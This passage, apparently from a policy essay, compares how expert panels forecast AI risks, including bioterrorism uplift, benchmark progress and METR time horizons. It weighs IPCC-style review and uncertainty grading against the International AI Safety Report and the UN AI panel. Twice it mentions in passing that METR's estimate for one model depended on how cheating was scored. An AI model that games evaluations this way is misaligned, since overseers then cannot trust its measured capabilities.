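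*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar conclusion by combining historical cases with expert estimates, a different method. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of how an attack would work in practice. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the calculation gave similar median figures, all with high uncertainty.

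The experts believed that the risk in 2028 was 0.3%, that it would be five times higher if AI matched the virologists, and that this would not happen until the 2030s. AI has already matched the virologists, so the experts have to give up at least one of their first two beliefs. It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5%, because the fivefold increase may be the belief they should give up.

A later survey suggests that experts would rather abandon the predicted increase in risk than raise their estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, some months after o3 had passed the virology test. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents,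 so no one necessarily contradicted their earlier answer. Still, a government that had prepared to act when AI matched the virologists would find that the later panel seemed no more worried than the earlier one.

One reasonable explanation is that someone who imagines AI matching top virologists by early 2026 may also imagine that it has improved unexpectedly fast at everything else, and raise their estimate for that reason. When AI does match them, the forecaster can see that some of those other improvements haven't happened. A government therefore can't always rely on a conditional forecast once the condition is met. Before an assessment body announces such a trigger, it should at least check whether existing models have already met it.

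### Predicting the laboratory trial

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the outcome of the trial in which novices tried laboratory tasks with or without AI. The predictions are therefore a rare test of expert judgement about AI's practical help rather than its benchmark scores. The table shows the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

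| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts ranked second of the three groups. The 17 virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Some of the difference could be luck because there were so few virologists, though the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the simulations the researchers ran to check this.

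The result changed opinions about epidemics only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable if novices' laboratory skill is only one of many things an attacker needs. But the estimates also seem to depend only loosely on that skill. Before the trial, respondents expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When they had to assume that a future trial would find 25% success with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%. The larger gap between the groups may explain part of the increase, but probably not all.

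The respondents did move closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and the range was much narrower in the second. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put specialists and superforecasters in teams, with prizes for accuracy, in the hope that they would converge through argument. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that they did not. New data may persuade people where discussion fails, but the respondents in the laboratory study saw each other's forecasts as well as the result, so they may have been responding to each other rather than to the result.

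### Benchmarks that moved faster than the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The panel's members seem to take the work seriously. Across the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

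In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that the best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%, four years earlier than the median expert expected.

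A reader's comment on that post points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still have about a 5% chance of solving at least five of 15. The score is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability than it looks. But the question was about the best score by any model, and a good forecaster would have allowed for a lucky result.

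LEAP's forecast for the time horizon was closer. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 8 May.

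The forecast could still prove right, but only if progress slowed abruptly for the rest of the year. The experts may have relied on an old trend. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as METR found for the years since 2019, it would grow from 1.5 hours in late April to about 3.4 hours by the end of December.

Both questions run to the end of 2026, and the second also shows that forecasts still depend on how capabilities are measured. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly depending on how cheating was treated, so a forecast's accuracy could depend on a scoring decision that METR made after the forecasters had answered.

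The 2022 tournament has a longer record, and 38 of its 172 questions are now settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' forecasts with the results on four tests of AI. Specialists had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The forecasts were furthest off on whether AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

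Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. In the same tournament, they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed.

The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple program that continued the existing trend. Pooling forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, so it helps little when nearly everyone underestimates how fast AI will improve. When forecasting the pace of AI progress, an assessment body should probably start from the trend and ask its experts for reasons to depart from it.

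### Does a poor record on benchmarks matter?

Supporters of expert panels can reply that misjudging how fast benchmark scores would rise does not show that experts misjudge harm. The laboratory trial gives them some support. The models participants used included o3, which had already matched the virologists on the written test, yet the AI group did no better on the main outcome. An expert could have missed the rise in test scores and still been right that novices would get little practical help.

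Most of the experts who tried to predict the trial's result got this wrong. Forecasters underestimated AI on benchmarks and overestimated it in the laboratory. These errors might partly cancel out in an estimate of the overall danger, but no government should count on that. Dates also matter, because a panel that expects a capability in the 2030s may advise a government to spend several years preparing safeguards that it already needs.

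Replacing specialists with superforecasters would not solve the problem. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions. They did worse than specialists on the AI benchmarks in 2022 and better on the laboratory trial. A simple explanation for both results is that superforecasters expect less change, which makes them more accurate than specialists only when little changes. Across all the settled questions in the 2022 tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

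The choice of test questions could therefore decide whose opinions get the most weight. If an assessment body weighted its members by how well they forecast benchmark scores, specialists would probably gain influence, and the body's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise. If it used forecasts of the laboratory trial instead, superforecasters would gain influence. The difference between the groups may be shrinking, since in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

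More seriously, accuracy on short-term questions has so far given almost no indication of who is right about the long term. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the settled questions with their estimates of the major risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

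For now, an assessment body has good reason to use a panel's arguments, its list of overlooked risks and its views on which safeguards would help, but much less reason to treat the panel's probability of catastrophe as a finding.

### Records that would settle more

Forecasts of further trials with novices would be the most useful addition, and respondents in the laboratory study have already made some. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that is about five people versus eight, a difference too small for a trial of the same size to detect reliably. Testing such forecasts would require several hundred participants or a measure of partial progress.

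Frequent, moderate harms would give quicker feedback on forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round of LEAP questions about financial losses from cybercrime, smaller incidents of harm from AI, and whether a major government will restrict the release of a model. The losses would make a particularly good test if forecasters also estimated the share AI would cause, although investigators would then need a way to measure that share.

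Some questions are less useful as tests. LEAP asks its members when more than half of them will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. This avoids the need for an agreed measure, but a member could do well by predicting colleagues' opinions rather than events.

The Delphi study's five-year period ends in 2030, but the experts' figures could be right even if no catastrophe happens by then, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks were connected. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, the expected number of risks that do so is at least 2.1. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe is at most 11%, and five years without one would be strong evidence against the figures. But one event could fall under several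 risks at once. In the extreme case, where the less likely catastrophes happen only as part of the most likely one, the chance of no catastrophe is almost 79%.

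## The case for a reviewed report with graded uncertainty

Experts who reject one another's probabilities can still agree on a report if each of them could challenge its findings and see how the authors responded. The IPCC works this way, and its authors do not need one measure for everything they assess. They write down what the published research supports, outside reviewers criticise the drafts, and the authors answer the criticisms in writing. The authors also use fixed terms to show how sure they are of each main finding.

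The best argument for copying this approach is that hostile readers have been testing it for decades. The IPCC's conclusions threaten large industries and imply expensive policies, so many people have had reason to look for mistakes. Around the start of 2010 they exposed an embarrassing one. The IPCC changed its procedures, but its central conclusions about warming survived. A government that distrusted an AI panel could likewise check how the panel had dealt with an objection, even if it trusted none of the available tests for dangerous capabilities.

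### From outline to approved summary

Under the rules in IPCC (2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope. This makes it harder for them to complain later that the authors answered the wrong questions. It also gives them some power over what the authors can discuss, and oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed references to fossil fuels.

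Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but elected scientific officers choose them and can add others. Each team should cover the range of scientific views, mix newcomers with veterans, and normally include at least two people from developing countries, so that no single school of thought or small group of rich countries controls a chapter. Hicks and Ward (2013) count 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries for the 2013 report on the physical science of climate change.

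The authors base the first draft mainly on peer-reviewed research. They have to describe each rival view that has significant scientific support and the arguments for it. Outside experts then review the draft, normally for eight weeks, and should catch scientific mistakes before governments comment. Governments and experts review the second draft together, and each government sends a single set of comments.

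Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who neither write nor review it, because authors might dismiss criticism of their own work. The editors check that the authors have considered reviewers' comments properly and, according to IPCC (2024), that the text reflects genuine controversies. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

The 2021 report on physical science drew 78,007 comments: 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 on the final version sent to governments. That is about 333 comments for each of its 234 authors. Anyone who suspects the authors ignored an objection can look it up. But with so many to answer, the authors can't have thought hard about every comment.

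Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording. This makes it awkward for a government to disown the summary later, while leaving scientists in charge of the scientific content.

It's less clear how well the authors can defend the summary. The AI researcher Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, writes that scientists can veto changes that don't reflect the scientific consensus. But the written rules only call for delegates to consult the lead authors so that the summary matches the report. They also let authors change an accepted chapter to match the approved summary, provided that they list the changes for governments. Ideally, the summary would be corrected to match the chapter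 instead.

Governments can cause delays at each of these steps. In late 2025 they once again failed to agree on a timeline for the next set of reports, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Many wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts.

### The glacier error and the 2010 review

In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, the IPCC wrote that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The claim came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in New Scientist magazine. Many of these glaciers are far too thick to melt that quickly. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the claim rested on poor evidence and that the authors had not applied its standards properly.

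The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall but needed reform. Reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication, but the authors had not adequately considered their comments. The council also criticised authors for expressing "high confidence" in some statements that had little supporting evidence or were too vague to refute.

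The IPCC's rules now include a protocol for investigating and correcting suspected errors and a procedure for using sources that are not peer-reviewed. The IPCC also created an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. At a session in Kampala, it made further decisions on the quality and transparency of review and on how governments approve summaries (IPCC, 2011).

The episode is mildly encouraging for supporters of the approach. The mistake was in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages, and it did not reach the summary for policymakers. The paragraph cited its source, so critics could trace the date back to a magazine. However, the error stood for more than two years. Himalayan glaciers changed little in that time, but if a mistake about AI stood as long, several generations of models could be replaced before it was corrected.

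### Confidence and likelihood

Reviewers can challenge a claim such as "this will probably happen" only if they know what the authors mean by "probably". The climate scientists Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed five levels of confidence in their 2000 guidance for the IPCC's third assessment. Each level had a range of probabilities, so "high confidence" meant a chance of 67% to 95%.

Their scale combined how probable an outcome is with how good the evidence is. The same probability can rest on good or poor evidence. Someone might give a 50% chance both that a fair coin will land heads and that a stranger will keep a promise, but only the coin estimate is based on knowledge.

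IPCC (2005), the guidance for the fourth assessment, had separate scales for confidence and likelihood but still explained confidence in terms of odds. The current approach comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which tells authors not to treat confidence as a probability. One aim was to get the different groups of authors to use the scales consistently, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010).

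Authors first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of research give consistent results. They then judge the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they state a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", or a probability. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without a confidence level. In cases between these two, they have some discretion.

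Likelihood terms are for findings that authors can put a probability on, using statistics, models or expert elicitation. "Virtually certain" means 99% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100%, "likely" 66% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. The terms for lower probabilities are "unlikely" (0% to 33%), "very unlikely" (0% to 10%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0% to 1%). The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should have high confidence in a finding before they use any of these terms, and they should not use "about as likely as not" to mean they don't know.

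Mastrandrea and colleagues also borrowed from expert elicitation. They warned that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down a private judgement before the discussion starts. The chapter should also contain a "traceable account" of how the team weighed the evidence, so that a reader who disputes a grade can find the step they disagree with, much as a sceptic can follow the calculation of methane's global warming potential.

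### How readers understand the terms

The terms help only if readers understand them as the authors intended, and experiments suggest that most readers don't. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers, 60% of them students, estimated the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind. For 132 volunteers, the sentences contained only the words, but about half of this group could click to open the IPCC's conversion table. The other 91 saw a range of probabilities printed beside each term. The accompanying table shows the median estimates.

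| Term | IPCC's meaning | Word only | Word with printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers who saw only the words gave estimates that were too close to 50% for nearly every term, and the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the conversion table helped only slightly. Printing the range beside the word helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. But even with the correct figure in the sentence, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was well above 10%.

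*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study that found the same problem beyond a single American campus, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Readers in every sample understood the terms as less extreme than intended, and printed ranges brought their interpretations closer to the intended meanings. The ranges also made readers of different languages understand the terms more similarly, which matters for a body with an international audience. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average estimate for "very unlikely" as 41%.

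Printing the numbers seems a better remedy than redefining terms such as "very likely". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used American readers' interpretations of the terms to set new ranges, then tested them on British and Australian readers. Under the IPCC's definitions, only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell in the right range, even though these readers had the conversion table. Under the new ranges, at least 40% did in each country. But in one version "very likely" would start at 65%, and a term that covers both 65% and 99% is not much use to a government.

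Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) quote two IPCC authors who disagreed about whether to change anything. One thought the IPCC should consider the research carefully. The other saw no need, because policymakers at the launch of a then-recent report had not seriously objected to the terms. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that policymakers understood the terms, because people who misread a word usually don't realize it.

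These misreadings could distort the debate about AI in both directions, even when the experts agree. If a panel called a catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning under 10%, many readers would think the chance was closer to a third. They would also underestimate the chance of a surge in AI-assisted fraud if the panel called it "very likely".

### Grading two claims about AI

The claim that AI systems have improved at coding should do well under the IPCC's scheme. The first step is to state it precisely enough that it could be wrong: the best systems of 2026 can complete programming tasks that the best systems of 2023 could not.

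The evidence is robust. METR's time horizons have grown for years, and scores on separate programming benchmarks have also risen. Some of these benchmarks have serious faults, but different groups built them in different ways, so their errors are unlikely to have all produced the same upward trend.

Agreement is high too. Marcus and Naam dispute how reliable the systems are and how much their scores mean in practice, not whether the systems have improved. The finding therefore warrants "very high confidence". Assessors could even state it as plain fact, which Mastrandrea and colleagues allow when the evidence is overwhelming.

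Attaching a likelihood term to a particular amount of progress would be a mistake, because METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and an ordinary statistical interval does not cover that choice. A claim that AI can do most of a programmer's job would need a separate and probably much lower grade.

The claim that AI gives novices substantial help in laboratory work needs a definition of "substantial", such as at least doubling the share of novices who succeed with only the internet. The authors also have to specify which models they mean.

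The direct evidence on the models of mid-2025 is mainly the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit but was too small to rule out a twofold one. Those models' scores on written virology tests are more alarming. For the models of late 2026, the report's authors would have to extrapolate from this limited evidence.

Agreement is also low, because the trial's results support both a reassuring and a worrying interpretation. The finding therefore gets "limited evidence, low agreement" and no confidence level. The authors should also explain what could raise or lower the effect, such as better models or wrong advice.

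A likelihood term would be hard to justify here because it requires high confidence. Hong and colleagues' later statistical model gave about an 85% probability that AI helped at least a little, which falls within the range for "likely", but that probability depends on one trial and the assumptions of one model. It also concerns any benefit at all, rather than a doubling.

A government could easily mistake a grade of "limited evidence, low agreement" for reassurance. The grade describes how much the experts know, so a large danger that nobody has studied properly would also receive it. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encouraged IPCC authors to describe improbable but severe outcomes, although critics argue that seeking consensus still leads authors to play down these outcomes.

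### What counts as agreement when the tests differ

The scheme assumes that authors can tell whether experts agree, which is difficult when the experts rely on different tests. Suppose ten experts all accept that a model scored 95% on a biology exam and that it gave novices little help in a laboratory trial. Six trust the exam more and conclude that the model is dangerous, while the other four trust the trial more and conclude that it isn't. Agreement is high about the results but fairly low about the conclusion and about which test is valid. If the authors write "medium agreement", readers cannot tell which of these it describes.

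Apparent agreement can be just as misleading. If all ten experts say that AI is becoming more dangerous, but five base this on biology exams and five on simulated network attacks, the authors might report high agreement. But if neither group has an opinion on the other's subject, each specific claim has at most five supporters.

Climate scientists have less trouble with this because two conflicting estimates of climate sensitivity cannot both be right, whereas an exam score and a novice's success rate can differ without either being wrong. The philosophers Jebeile and Drouet (2014) point out in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC* that combining judgements about different kinds of uncertainty is difficult even in climate science.

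The IPCC's guidance offers a partial solution, which is to consider grading two findings separately when one depends on the other. An AI panel could express very high confidence that models answer written virology questions as well as specialists do, but report limited evidence and low agreement on whether this ability helps a novice in a laboratory. It could also grade the resulting harm separately. The report would be longer, but readers would see that the experts disagree about validity, and researchers would know which experiment to run next.

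### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, host the process. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and forming consensus about it. In his view, the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence well but already takes many months to write, and no established body forms consensus on evidence for AI policy. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, and others could take part remotely through its existing online system for reviewing papers.

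He suggests some cheap pilots. A standing working group could meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track could invite papers that analyse conflicting evidence or survey researchers' views. The conference could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey its community before and after the event. The results would show whether going further was worthwhile.

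The first topic Bommasani suggests is which capability evaluations to trust. EU law, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but experts have not agreed on what that is. A second topic is thresholds, including whether the computing power used to train a model is a reasonable proxy for its risk.

Bommasani considers two objections. The first is that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy and that the questions he has chosen depend heavily on technical expertise. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much to reach consensus. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to study it. His example is that experts broadly agree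 that assessors should judge openly released models by how much they add to existing risks, though they still dispute the size of that added risk.

The reply about disagreement is persuasive for questions of method but less so for questions of harm, where AI experts have no shared quantity to estimate. Many AI researchers also know little about virology or criminal hacking, so a consensus at NeurIPS on whether a biology test predicts real danger would need many people who do not normally attend.

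Industry influence is another problem. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies help fund NeurIPS and have a strong presence among its attendees and leaders, but thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper review. That works when one reviewer has a connection to one author and can step aside, but it would be harder if a large share of the participants worked for companies that would have to run whichever tests the conference endorsed.

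Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN created its scientific panel, and he warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment it. A separate NeurIPS verdict on how dangerous AI is might therefore do more harm than good. A working group that graded individual evaluations and said what each can and cannot show would compete less with the UN panel. It could also give the panel a firmer basis for judging whether the experts it cites really agree.

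## How the two international AI reports were written

Neither of the two international AI reports went through the IPCC's full procedure. No government approved the text of either, and neither has a fixed scale of terms for confidence and likelihood. The writers had months rather than years to describe dangers that nobody can measure well. Sometimes they gave a range or set out both sides of a dispute, but elsewhere they wrote one confident sentence on a question that experts had not settled.

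### Who writes the International AI Safety Report, and who decides

The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its main editions have followed the schedule of the summits held after Bletchley. The interim version came out in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second shortly before the India summit of 2026. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025. The summits give officials a reason to read the report, but their dates also prevent the writers from spending an extra year on a difficult chapter.

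More than 30 people write the report, led by Bengio as Chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Some of them have worked on the problem of reaching agreement. Malcolm Murray, who led the study of AI-assisted malware, is a chapter lead, and Bommasani, who made the NeurIPS proposal, is in the writing group. Outside specialists review early drafts in their own subjects. A combined draft then goes to an advisory panel of government nominees, to 24 senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups.

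Governments give technical feedback through the advisory panel, which has no veto. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists the panel's members as one representative each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The countries include China but not the United States, where most leading developers are based.

Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the writers were assessing. Company staff can correct mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they have an interest in how the findings are worded. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers consider the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate". Their account mentions no review editors and no published comments or replies, so a reader who suspects that a company got a sentence softened has no easy way to check.

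The writing team has full discretion over the content, and Bengio, the Chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. The published procedure includes no vote or other rule for settling disagreements within the team. Under a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the Chair. The contributors write that they differ on some points but share the belief that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

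This arrangement is fast. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out in early February 2026. IPCC delegates could not have approved a summary line by line in that time. But a government can more easily ignore a finding it dislikes, because its delegates never accepted the wording.

### A narrower scope, with scenarios and outside forecasts

The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright as well as more extreme dangers. For 2026, the team dropped those four subjects and concentrated on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say they did this because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because the UN's new panel would be looking at the broader effects of AI.

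The decision made sense as a division of labour, but it also made agreement harder, because the writers had chosen the subjects that, by their own account, scientists understand least. Some of these had little evidence to summarise, so the writers included scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes.

The OECD describes four scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after about 1960, AI could quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but its work would need a lot of checking. If progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did, AI systems could become useful assistants. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI could do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did from 2000, AI could match or surpass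 people across cognitive work.

The OECD considers all four outcomes plausible and assigns them no probabilities. Optimists and sceptics can both accept the list, which is probably much of its appeal. It helps ministries with contingency planning because they can check whether a policy would still work under each outcome, but it is much less useful to a ministry that has money for only one plan.

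Some of the scenarios already look less likely than others. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that improvement in AI capabilities had not slowed and was "potentially accelerating". Unlike in the OECD's first scenario, progress did not stall immediately after 2025, though it could still stall before 2030.

The outside forecasts include probabilities, and one of them went out of date even faster. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath benchmark. The UN panel put the best score at 88% by the spring of 2026, on a set that also includes harder problems.

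Other forecasts show how much forecasters disagree. In a pilot study, participants estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. By reporting figures like these, the writers can show the size of a disagreement without having to endorse either number.

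### The UN panel's first four months

The General Assembly set up the UN panel through resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from all five UN regional groups, with no more than two from any country. The United States has two members, but it is not on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March, online. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them they had a few months to set their working methods, choose priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, or between four and five a week. The panel released its assessment on 1 July, five days before governments gathered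 in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Members are UN experts on mission, a status that requires them to promise not to take instructions from any government. Guterres said they were also independent of companies and of the UN itself, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. UN staff helped with drafting and editing but answered to the members on the content.

The members' account mentions no outside review before publication. They describe the preliminary report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests the main round of criticism was to come afterwards. That was probably unavoidable in four months, but it means the preliminary report had less outside checking than even a first IPCC draft gets before governments see it.

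The panel's rule of "broad consensus" lets members support the report without endorsing every point. The disclaimer describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The panel has 40 members from many disciplines, so a stricter rule might have produced a very short report.

A reader cannot tell how much support any one finding has. Suppose that the report contains 100 findings and each of the 40 members privately rejects five of them, making 200 objections in all. The disclaimer would be true if the objections were spread evenly, leaving every finding with 38 supporters, and also if they all fell on just ten findings, each rejected by half the panel.

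A government also should not treat the two AI reports as independent of each other. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers on the Safety Report and members of the UN panel. The UN panel's report also cites the Safety Report, for instance on the evidence dilemma and on developers' control over safety testing. When both reports make the same point, the UN panel's report may add little evidence to the Safety Report.

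### Three procedures compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; elected scientific officers choose them | The UK commissioned the Chair; 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated the advisory panel | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Who reviews | Outside experts, then experts and governments together; review editors check how authors respond | Subject specialists, then the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society | The members; wider consultation follows the preliminary report |
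| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | The writing team, with the Chair ultimately responsible | The members, by broad consensus |
| How uncertainty is worded | Fixed terms for confidence and likelihood | Ordinary words, ranges, forecasts and scenarios, with evidence gaps in each section | Ordinary words and some ranges, with one list of evidence gaps |
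| How dissent is recorded | Authors describe rival views; the IPCC publishes comments and replies | Opposing views in the text; a general disclaimer for contributors | Some opposing views in the text; a general disclaimer for members |
| How often it reports | Large reports several years apart | About once a year, with two updates in late 2025 | Once a year, with thematic briefs in between |

The AI reports take much less time to produce, but the comments and replies on their drafts are not published. A reader who disputes a sentence can therefore usually check the cited research but not the argument that led to the wording.

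Bengio and colleagues also use "likely" without a fixed definition, so readers have to guess whether it means the same thing each time. They write that general-purpose AI "will likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, which is a forecast about the whole economy. They also write that adoption in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely" remains below 10%, which is an estimate of a present-day statistic. An IPCC author would have needed high confidence and a probability of at least 66% to use the word in either sentence.

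### How long a task AI can complete

Both reports make a prominent claim about the length of tasks that AI can complete. Bengio and colleagues list among their key developments that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. The executive summary by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites "one study" that found the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Neither the list of key developments nor the executive summary gives a success rate.

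| Where the claim appears | Task length or growth | Success rate given |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, key developments | About half an hour | None |
| Safety Report, current capabilities | 25 minutes | 80% |
| Safety Report, current capabilities | Just over two hours | 50% |
| Safety Report, capabilities by 2030 | 30 minutes, doubling about every seven months | 80% |
| UN report, executive summary | Doubling every four to seven months | None |
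| UN report, chart of METR's results | Doubling every 6.6 months, then every 4.6 months since October 2024 | None |

The half-hour figure comes from Kwa and colleagues at METR and is based on an 80% success rate. A system at that level fails one time in five, so "reliably" is a generous description. The Safety Report's section on future capabilities acknowledges that 80% is probably too low for many professional settings if AI is to work alone. At METR's better-known 50% standard, the headline would have been "just over two hours". Both figures are accurate, but a minister would probably find the second much more impressive.

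The source of the UN panel's claim is harder to identify because the sentence has no citation. It is most likely a chart later in the report, which the panel adapted from Epoch AI and which uses METR's time horizons. The chart doesn't give a success rate either, but its scale runs up to four hours, which fits METR's 50% horizons better than its 80% ones. The writers may also have had another of METR's estimates in mind, since 4.6 would normally round to five rather than four.

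If "four to seven months" comes from the chart, it is misleading in a more important way. The chart shows a slower rate up to October 2024 and a faster one since, but the range reads like uncertainty about a single rate. Someone who expects recent progress to continue should use the faster rate, not the middle of the range.

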